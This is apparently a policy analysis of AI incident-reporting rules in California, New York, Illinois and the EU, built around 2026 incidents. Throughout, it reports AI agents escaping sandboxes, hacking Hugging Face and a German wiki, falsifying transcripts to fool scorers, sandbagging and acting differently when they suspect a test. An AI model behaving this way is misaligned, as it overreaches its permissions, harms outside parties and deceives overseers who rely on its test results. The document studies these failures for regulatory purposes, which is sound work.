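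These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, order the company to reduce a risk, have a model withdrawn from the market, and impose fines. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, that would be $600 million.

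It may not use these powers often. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with companies as the "first tool of choice", with formal powers available if those are not enough.

Article 73 contains a separate duty to report serious incidents with "high-risk" AI systems, but it did not become enforceable with the rest. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, legislators have postponed the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

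| Where | Event | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
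| Illinois, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after reasonable belief | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| All three states | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police | As above |
| EU Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
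| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | AI Office | As above |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days | AI Office | As above |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | AI Office | As above |

Two hypothetical cases show how differently these rules work. In the first, staff at a large frontier developer notice a gap in the logs of an internal coding agent on 1 March 2027. On 5 March they establish that the model switched off a monitor and wrote false log entries to hide this. Two analysts conclude that the model could evade control in far more dangerous ways. Their managers order a review, and the reviewers reach the same conclusion on 12 March.

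Under New York and Illinois law, the company probably had a reasonable belief on 5 March that an incident had occurred, so its report is due on 8 March. In California, it can argue that it discovered the incident only on 12 March and so has until 27 March. The EU Code probably requires no report, because the model harmed nobody and its weights never left the company.

In the second case, outsiders copy the weights of a model already on sale in Europe, and no injury has followed. The Code gives the company five days to report the theft. None of the three states requires a report. American law is therefore stricter than European law about deception but less strict about theft.

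It is also uncertain whether the EU's AI Act requires companies to report an incident with an unreleased model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Kodama and Chen quote, leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, although the Code asks companies to manage risks throughout development. The state laws clearly cover internal use.

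### Who may read a filed report

The public is not entitled to get critical safety incident reports from the authorities, because SB 53 exempts them from the California Public Records Act, which otherwise entitles people to see government documents. The exemption also applies to companies' summaries of internal-use risk and to covered employees' reports. The legislature's stated reason is that these documents may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

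This is a good reason to withhold some of a report's contents, since a report on stolen weights might reveal a security hole that is still open. It is a weaker reason to withhold every report permanently, including the date and the name of the company. SB 53 does not provide for releasing a report once the danger has passed.

In California, the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. New York's office has similar discretion and must consider sending reports to the state attorney general. In Illinois, companies report directly to the attorney general, who can sue them. Aviation's voluntary system keeps reports from the enforcement agency because people might otherwise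 stay silent. Reporting is mandatory in frontier AI, which makes the Illinois arrangement easier to defend, but a company with a borderline case may well take longer to decide whether to report.

New York and Illinois each have their own exemptions from public records requests, but both seem to cite the wrong section by mistake. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) exempts summaries of internal-use risk filed under section 1421, although the duty to file them is in section 1422 itself. Illinois exempts covered employees' reports "made under Section 30", but its whistleblower provisions are in Section 20. Courts would probably follow what the legislatures meant, but until one does, an employee in Illinois cannot be completely sure that their report will stay out of the public record.

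In Europe, the AI Act's confidentiality rules apply to information that companies send to the AI Office. The Code also provides that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The state reporting provisions contain nothing similar.

Starting on 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly public report with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. New York's reports start in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. These reports may have little to aggregate, because there are few frontier developers and few events meet the definition. If there is only one incident in a year, officials will find it hard to describe in detail without identifying the company.

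None of these exemptions prevents a company from publishing its own account. Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, but California's officials only have to review reports from developers.

### Calls for amendment

Pressure to broaden California's definition grew in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the episode and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company wanted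 it to "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang 2026). The order did not amend SB 53, and regulations cannot change a definition in a statute. By early December, there was no sign of an enacted change to the law's reporting rules. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law by 1 January 2027, but only to which models and companies it covers, not which incidents they must report.

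New York's new office may adopt rules to implement the RAISE Act and consider additional reporting requirements if they would improve safety and transparency. Cooley points out that California's agency has no comparable power. The New York office could probably use its power to ask for reports of stolen weights or failed controls without waiting for the legislature, although a company might challenge a rule that restored much of what lawmakers had just repealed.

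## Containment failures and security breaches

The attack that prompted these calls for amendment was a containment failure, in which a model acts outside the environment its developer confined it to or outsiders gain unauthorized access to a model. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. According to a detailed chronology OpenAI later published, some of its staff had seen early signs about six weeks before the break-in.

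### What OpenAI knew, and when

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, a model had to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to get an accurate measurement, and it ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were not supposed to have internet access. Perhaps a third of the tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and from the longer technical report that OpenAI published with it on 26 August.

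| Date | What the agents did | What people knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, one left a note on an internal software server, asking other agents for a missing file | No sign that staff noticed |
| 26 May | Some reached the internet without permission | Around this time, one OpenAI team saw message-board activity and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Some took administrator control of the server | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced the activity to the hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
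| 4–7 July | Their traffic knocked out the server | Security staff found the takeover, rebuilt the server and let the tests resume |
| 8–13 July | They got back onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI realized |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced that an unknown attacker had broken in; OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19–21 July | Some took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to the agents; it told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July |

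The late-May sighting matters most, but OpenAI does not identify the team that made it or say whom the team told. A month later, the on-call staff also worked out that agents were using the server as a message board. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board in early July, when OpenAI repaired the server and restarted the tests.

OpenAI accepts that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. It has since told responders to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule had existed on 27 June, it might well have stopped the test. OpenAI was not monitoring the models' written reasoning during these tests, but says its current system for doing so would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

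The public learned of all this in stages. Hugging Face's notice of 16 July described more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already gone to the police. OpenAI's 21 July post admitting responsibility mentioned none of the earlier signs (OpenAI, 2026). A week later, OpenAI added that the agents had also used accounts on four other services. OpenAI staff described the message board at a security conference on 5 August, and the full reports followed three weeks later.

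### Scale and harm

About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports these figures and concludes that the agents' main goal was to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

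The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They took credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. The attack injured nobody, and the damage was presumably far below the $1 billion threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk.

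The intrusion could have been much worse, since the method did not depend on the victim being a technology company. Hugging Face had a capable security team that noticed and stopped it before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible, but a hospital might not have been able to detect or stop the same attack.

### The limits on the outside investigation

OpenAI invited two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what the agents had done. Three of their staff spent six days at OpenAI's offices, without payment, and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out everything in May.

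The two sides agreed on seven questions, all about the models and the test. The investigators could ask what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they concealed anything. They could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, the quality of the company's own investigation or its plans to prevent a recurrence.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, apart from the general terms of the arrangement. It cut some details of how the main model was trained and used. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where their report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They could not run the main model themselves. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to get through the transcripts, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

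They nevertheless call the exercise an excellent precedent, and it did produce facts that OpenAI might not have published on its own. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, credits them with showing that the attack was part of an elaborate cover-up of cheating. Earlier accounts had described it as a search for answers.

But neither report examines why the warnings of May and June went no further. The outside investigators had agreed not to ask, and OpenAI postponed reviewing its own procedures. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that what OpenAI knew, and when, remains an open question.

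California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an inquiry that could answer this question. Unlike METR, he can compel a company to hand over documents. SB 53 also lets him sue a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework, so he does not need to show that OpenAI failed to file a required report. Members of Congress have also demanded key records from OpenAI, with little success.

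METR wants independent investigators to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and analyse the training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has counted 44 cases of misbehaviour by large developers' agents, including escapes from tests, falsified results and actions that users did not want.

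### Why California received no report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office later defended this to Mission Local, saying that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but the critics had a narrower objection, that a developer had no duty to tell the state even after it lost control of hundreds of agents and they broke into another company.

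The office was probably right about the law as written, though the opposing argument is stronger than it first appears. Nobody died or was injured, and no catastrophe occurred, so only the deception category could apply. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers evaluations designed to elicit deception, and ExploitGym measures hacking. Sixteen days after Snow's testimony, Wijk and colleagues published evidence that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

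The falsifications were small experiments meant to fool an automated scorer, so OpenAI could reasonably deny that they showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Still, the state had to form its view largely from what the company chose to publish.

Scott Wiener told KQED in July that he still thought SB 53 was strong. By September he was comparing it unfavourably with SB 1047, his earlier bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. He told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident because incidents could become reportable under it in several ways.

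He is very likely right about July. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours of an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm through events such as a model acting without a user's request or a critical failure of controls. New York's original RAISE Act used nearly the same wording, and its sponsor, Alex Bores, makes the same claim about it. OpenAI has called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, so it could hardly have denied that the risk had increased. It could much more easily have denied this about the events of late May, when agents had left each other notes and found a way onto the internet.

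Calvin goes further, suggesting that the audits in SB 1047 could have helped prevent such a loss of control, a claim that is harder to judge. The agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in a sandbox that OpenAI had tested. An auditor might also have missed those flaws, but could easily have noticed that the company did not monitor the models' reasoning during its most dangerous tests. Newsom's office responded to the criticism by pointing to SB 53, which it said "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

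### The German website, Anthropic and Meta

On 4 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German website. The article, which CP24 published as *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), describes DseWiki, a wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. Starting in May, agents used it to exchange advice on cheating in tests, getting round OpenAI's restrictions and hiding what they were doing. The site's moderator began deleting pages in June, and the agents made backups.

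Two outside researchers found the pages in late August and counted more than 15,000 edits. Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026), an AFP report, puts the number of messages at about 18,000.

Reuters' sources said OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Four people said attempts to investigate the wider pattern met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI called the claim about its legal team false. It also said the wiki was unconnected to Hugging Face and so did not belong in that incident report.

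Nolan (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the Reuters article. After the July hack, two members of Congress had asked the company whether it knew of any similar cases, and it had refused to answer.

On 28 July, OpenAI said it had found no other activity as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack, which it described as a "platform-level compromise". That statement could have been accurate even if the company already knew about the wiki, because anyone may edit a wiki and the agents did not have to break into it.

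Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, points out that the EU Code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' messages does not clearly count as either. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) confirms that OpenAI sent the European Commission an incident report anyway. The Commission would not say when the report arrived.

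A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems" (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

Other developers have had similar failures. In April, Anthropic disclosed that an early version of its Mythos model had escaped from an isolated system. A researcher had challenged it to escape, but it then went beyond the challenge and gained access to the wider internet. The researcher learned of the escape from an email the model sent.

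A more serious case followed in the summer, when an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relies on Euronews reporting, says that the EU's AI Office has sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies.

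Meta has also disclosed that its agents gained unauthorized access to another organization's working systems. Mission Local reports that SB 53 covered none of these incidents.

Both main victims noticed that something was wrong. Hugging Face could investigate and had 17,000 actions to study. The wiki's moderator only deleted strange pages, and nobody outside OpenAI publicly explained them until September. Authorities therefore cannot count on victims to report what a developer leaves out.

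### Theft of model weights

The other kind of failure is outsiders getting hold of the model. A developer can still shut down a model that escapes from a sandbox, as OpenAI did in July, but if someone copies the weights, the developer cannot get the copy back or turn it off.

The thief can also run the model without the developer's safeguards, which may make a large difference. After the July attack, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model tried to compromise the infrastructure around it. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, neither of which a thief would have to use.

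SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect their models from theft (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). They do not have to report a theft until someone is hurt as a result.

A trigger based on theft of a model's weights would be simpler to apply than one based on the model's behaviour, because nobody has to interpret what the model was doing. But theft can be hard to prove. Suppose a company's logs show that an unknown account read 60% of the files containing a model's weights before the connection dropped, and the previous week's logs are missing. The company can truthfully say that it knows of no completed theft, so if the law requires confirmation, it may never have to report. A better rule would apply as soon as staff reasonably believe that someone has copied the weights or tried to, much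 like the rule on attempted theft of nuclear material from American enrichment plants.

That rule would produce some false alarms. If an engineer moves weights to the wrong internal server, it may look like theft for a few hours, but the company could easily correct its report the next day.

The trigger should cover the copying of model weights by a model as well as by a person. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents had administrator control of a research cluster and many of its keys. Agents with that much access might eventually be able to send their own weights to an outside server, and the authorities would need to know as urgently as if a person had done it.

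### OpenAI's proposals

On 21 August, OpenAI published a request to amend SB 53 so that the law would cover models still in training or evaluation, require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* quotes OpenAI's definition of a serious incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

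This definition fits the Hugging Face attack closely and very little else. The German wiki had no relevant controls to bypass and contained nothing confidential. The agents' takeover of OpenAI's own server in June would probably not count either, because the server did not belong to a third party. A reporting duty based on this definition would be unlikely to give the authorities much warning before an attack on another company.

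OpenAI addressed a second, broader proposal to Congress on 9 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists incident-reporting rules, mandatory monitoring for misalignment, independent assessment and tests that a model must pass before deployment. OpenAI also asked for prompt written notice whenever a model circumvents security controls. As summarized, this requirement would apply to the developer's own controls as well as a third party's, so it would cover what happened in May. Its effect would depend largely on who receives the notice and how soon.

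Several critics question OpenAI's motives. Calvin welcomed its admission that a model can be dangerous before release, but found its professed support for SB 53 "a little funny" given its earlier conduct. Pranav Dixit, a journalist at Business Insider, suggested that OpenAI gets to advertise how good its unreleased models are at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, complained about companies that deplore an irresponsible race while fighting sensible rules. These criticisms may be fair, and they are reasons to read the proposals carefully, but a rule can be useful whatever its sponsor's motives.

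A more substantial objection is that extra requirements could reduce competition. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that they could form a "moat" around established companies, because smaller ones would struggle to pay for the required staff and technology. OpenAI made a similar argument against state rules in 2025. Kimura also accepts that the protections may be necessary.

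The objection has some force against compulsory monitoring, which OpenAI says takes a meaningful amount of computing power. It is much weaker against written notice, which might take a few hours of staff time per incident and, under SB 53, would be required only of developers that can afford to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. However, a law that required notice without monitoring would give companies a reason not to monitor. OpenAI's reasoning monitors were not running on the hacking tests, so in July it had little to report until an alert about its own network went off.

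### Three triggers tested on the timeline

The table applies three possible reporting triggers to the OpenAI case: when a model first does something unexplained, when it first bypasses a control, and when it first reaches an outside system. It assumes that the company must report within 72 hours of an employee learning of the event, and compares each deadline with 11 July, when the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers.

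| Trigger | First occurred | When staff apparently knew | Report due | Relative to the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained behaviour | 12 May | About 26 May | About 29 May | 43 days before |
| Control bypassed | 26 May | About 26 May | About 29 May | 43 days before |
| Outside system reached | 13 May | 20 July | 23 July | 12 days after |

The outside-system trigger does worst, although the event it covers happened early. On 13 May, an agent used a Hugging Face user's leaked credentials to search for a file, and on 26 May other agents used leaked user credentials to create files on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence that the 26 May activity was connected with the July attack. The trigger would have failed as an early warning because OpenAI seems to have learned of both episodes only when it investigated. It would still be worth having to help the victim, with a deadline of hours,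 because Hugging Face spent several days investigating an attacker it could not identify.

Requiring companies to report unexplained behaviour would have produced a report no sooner than requiring them to report bypassed controls, since the same team noticed both at about the same time. The start of the unexplained behaviour is also hard to date. The table uses the first note between agents, but OpenAI also records an unexpected file on 20 April and an agent's failed attempt on 8 May to get past the server's restrictions. Models in training constantly do odd things, and if a company had to report all of them, very few of its reports would be useful to the authorities.

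A bypassed control is the most useful of the three because it happened early, staff could recognize it, and it did not require anyone to predict a disaster. But the deadline changes if the company can choose whose knowledge counts. The report would have been due 11 days before the break-in if the clock had started with the on-call staff on 27 June, but only three days before if it had started when security staff found the takeover on 5 July. The law should therefore count what any responsible employee knows, including the team that saw the activity in May.

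A report alone would not have stopped the tests, and California might not have known what to do with it. The main benefit might have been inside OpenAI, where someone senior would have had to sign the report and would presumably have asked the team what they had seen.

The case for this trigger looks stronger in hindsight. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models had escaped from sandboxes before and that the company always tried to patch the holes, so the events of late May may have looked routine. The reports could be numerous, though probably not unmanageable. If there were ten times as many incidents as the 44 METR has documented, and each took four hours to assess, one official could assess them all in 11 months. The law could reduce the number of reports by covering only controls that keep a model away from the internet, other systems or its own monitoring records.

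Unexplained behaviour is better used as grounds for an employee disclosure. A member of the May team who found the agents' notes alarming could have described them to an official without first establishing which control had failed, though the law might not have protected that person.

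## Evaluation tampering by models and by developers

Evaluation tampering is anything a model or person does that makes a safety test give a false result. Companies rely on these results when they decide whether to release a model and when they write the risk summaries they send to California. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to fool the automated scorer of a hacking test. If they had fooled it without attacking anyone, OpenAI might simply have recorded a wrong score.

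### Models that cheat or hold back

About two weeks before the break-in, METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. The model exploited bugs in the test or used methods the task ruled out. The model's estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts those attempts.

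| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have done those tasks without cheating, and it may well have been able to do some of them. METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Because its own measurement had failed, the independent evaluator based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI, the company it was evaluating.

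Cheating can also inflate a score without anyone noticing at first. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which web-search test it was taking and obtained the answers.

Sandbagging, when a model performs below its ability, is harder to detect because a deliberately weak answer looks like an honest failure. Apollo Research, a British testing organization, demonstrated it in December 2024 with an arithmetic test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet normally got 99% of the questions right, but it got 34% after reading in a document that a high score would lead its developers to remove its arithmetic skills. The testers could see the difference only because they already knew how good the model was at arithmetic, and testers don't have that knowledge when they check a new model for a dangerous ability.

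### Models that suspect a test

A model can also distort a result by recognizing the test. Developers describe this problem in system cards, the reports on a model's tests that they publish at release. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 says it suspects it is being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Mythos 5 does not always put this awareness into words, according to its card (Anthropic, June 2026). Counts based on what models write are therefore a lower bound, as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out.

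Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity and found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour audit, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites these figures and criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without one, nobody can tell whether the audit made the model look safer than it is, or by how much.

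Experiments seem to conflict on the size of the effect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that invited cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

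By contrast, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. The results moved substantially in one direction if the description was right and in the other if it was wrong. The two findings are compatible because peralice added a line telling the model what the benchmark measured.

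Hsu and Arnesen, who work at OpenAI, also found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Most people fear the opposite, that models will behave better in tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains how both can happen. A model may behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences.

*SayDo* (2026), which tested models that control robots, found the more familiar pattern of safer behavior when a model suspects a test. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning showed suspicion of a test and in 39% of the others. The suspicion may not be the cause, since a blatant danger could make a model both more suspicious and more careful. If it is the cause, tests will increasingly understate unsafe behavior as models become more suspicious. At DeepSeek's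 rates, a model with a true rate of 39% would have a measured rate of 36% if it suspected a test in a fifth of episodes, and about 26% if it did so in nine-tenths.

One remedy is to make tests look like ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI removes identifying details from real conversations and has an unreleased model continue them from an early point. OpenAI says this seems to reduce test awareness significantly, but the method only represents risks that are reasonably common in current use, so it is unlikely to reveal how a model would behave in a rare emergency. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize that it was being tested.

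### Tampering by people

*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) lists what an outside evaluator might witness at a frontier developer. The company could report its results selectively, design a test that predictably understates a model's ability, misrepresent results to regulators, or release a system after tests had shown substantial risks. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues raise these possibilities to show why evaluators need legal protection, and do not accuse any company.

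In April 2025, Meta advertised its Llama 4 Maverick model with a score from LMArena, a website where users vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. The score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, which Meta had not released. Meta's announcement mentioned an experimental version, but LMArena said the company should have made the difference clearer. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

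Meta had an interest in making its model look more capable. But when developers test for dangerous abilities, they have an incentive to make a model look less capable, because a low score can mean fewer safeguards and an earlier launch.

The Volkswagen emissions scandal is a much clearer case of a company corrupting a safety test. From 2009, the company sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University reported the discrepancy in 2014 after measuring emissions during normal driving. Volkswagen then misled American regulators about the cause for more than a year. According to the statement of facts in its 2017 plea agreement, an employee explained the software to California officials in August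 2015, against instructions from supervisors.

Outsiders could find the discrepancy because anyone can buy a car and drive it, but nobody outside an AI company can buy and test an unreleased model. In both industries, though, the explanation for a discrepancy is likely to come from an insider.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that detected the test, but an AI model may learn to detect tests without anyone intending it. So a developer whose model behaves better when tested has not necessarily done anything wrong. But if staff have measured the difference and the company still gives regulators only the better figure, it is doing something close to what Volkswagen did. A company that never measures the difference has nothing to disclose, which makes cheema's complaint more serious than it first appears.

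Pressure on evaluators is harder to document, partly because it can be implicit. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood the review to be about confidentiality, changed none of its conclusions, and considers such reviews reasonable. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

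### Should events in a test be exempt?

SB 53's exception for tests designed to provoke deception avoids giving companies a reason to test less. METR's findings support this argument. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and shared GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour, which included attempts to have another copy of the model conceal evidence. It would be more worried by a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. A rule that treated every bad test result as an incident would favour companies whose tests found little misbehaviour, whatever the reason.

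The argument is much weaker when a model does something to people outside the test. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions across 10 of those runs in which agents went beyond their task and targeted real people or organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)). In the worst case, an agent invented several people to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

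Anthropic's own tests had similar failures. Anthropic first disclosed three, then found a fourth while assembling records for METR. In all four, the instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. One model attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

These accidents revealed misalignment that the planned tests had missed. In June, Anthropic's system card had rated Mythos 5 as better behaved than most earlier Claude models. The company now acknowledges that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tested the model on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

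Deleting California's exception would not by itself have made AISI's incident reportable, because the agents deceived strangers, not their developer, and nobody was hurt. To get reports of such events, lawmakers would have to add a category for unauthorized effects on outsiders and apply it wherever the effects began.

AISI's experience also suggests that disclosure need not stop testing. It published its report a week after discovering the incident and paused its riskiest hacking tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI could resume most evaluations by 1 October, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring. But AISI has no product to launch and no competitors, so a company might react differently. Waiving penalties for prompt reports, as for near misses, would reduce that risk.

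The duty to report should depend on what the model did, whatever it believed. On 30 July, Anthropic said that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they mistook the targets for part of a simulation. It has since withdrawn that explanation, accepting that it had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 carried on much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the incident because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. If the duty to report depended on the model's beliefs, a company could make the same mistake in good faith and conclude that it had nothing to report.

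### A dividing line

Most cases would fall into three groups. The company should report an event if the model affected systems or people outside the test without their consent, or if anyone relied on a result for a release decision, a public safety claim or an official filing and that result now appears wrong enough to change the conclusion. If neither happened but the model's conduct made a result unreliable, staff should record the finding, keep the transcripts and describe the problem in the next periodic summary. Anything else is an ordinary test error, which staff can just fix.

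Suppose an engineer finds that a scoring script has marked 30 dangerous answers as refusals, and the team corrects the script and repeats the test before anyone uses the result. This is an ordinary error. It would become reportable if the engineer found the fault a month after release and the corrected score crossed the company's own danger threshold.

In a hypothetical case, a model answers 35% of questions correctly on a virology test but 60% when the same questions appear as routine laboratory work. The testers suspect sandbagging but cannot prove it. They should record both scores and base decisions on the higher one. The state does not need an immediate report unless the company has already relied on the lower score.

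The event in the British hacking exercise is reportable even though the malicious code was never accepted. A company in AISI's position might say that the agents never left the test, since AISI had deliberately given them internet access, but the volunteer had not agreed to take part and AISI had no authority to agree on the volunteer's behalf. Since AISI is not a frontier developer, the duty to report would fall on Anthropic, and on OpenAI for the two actions by its model, once AISI had told them.

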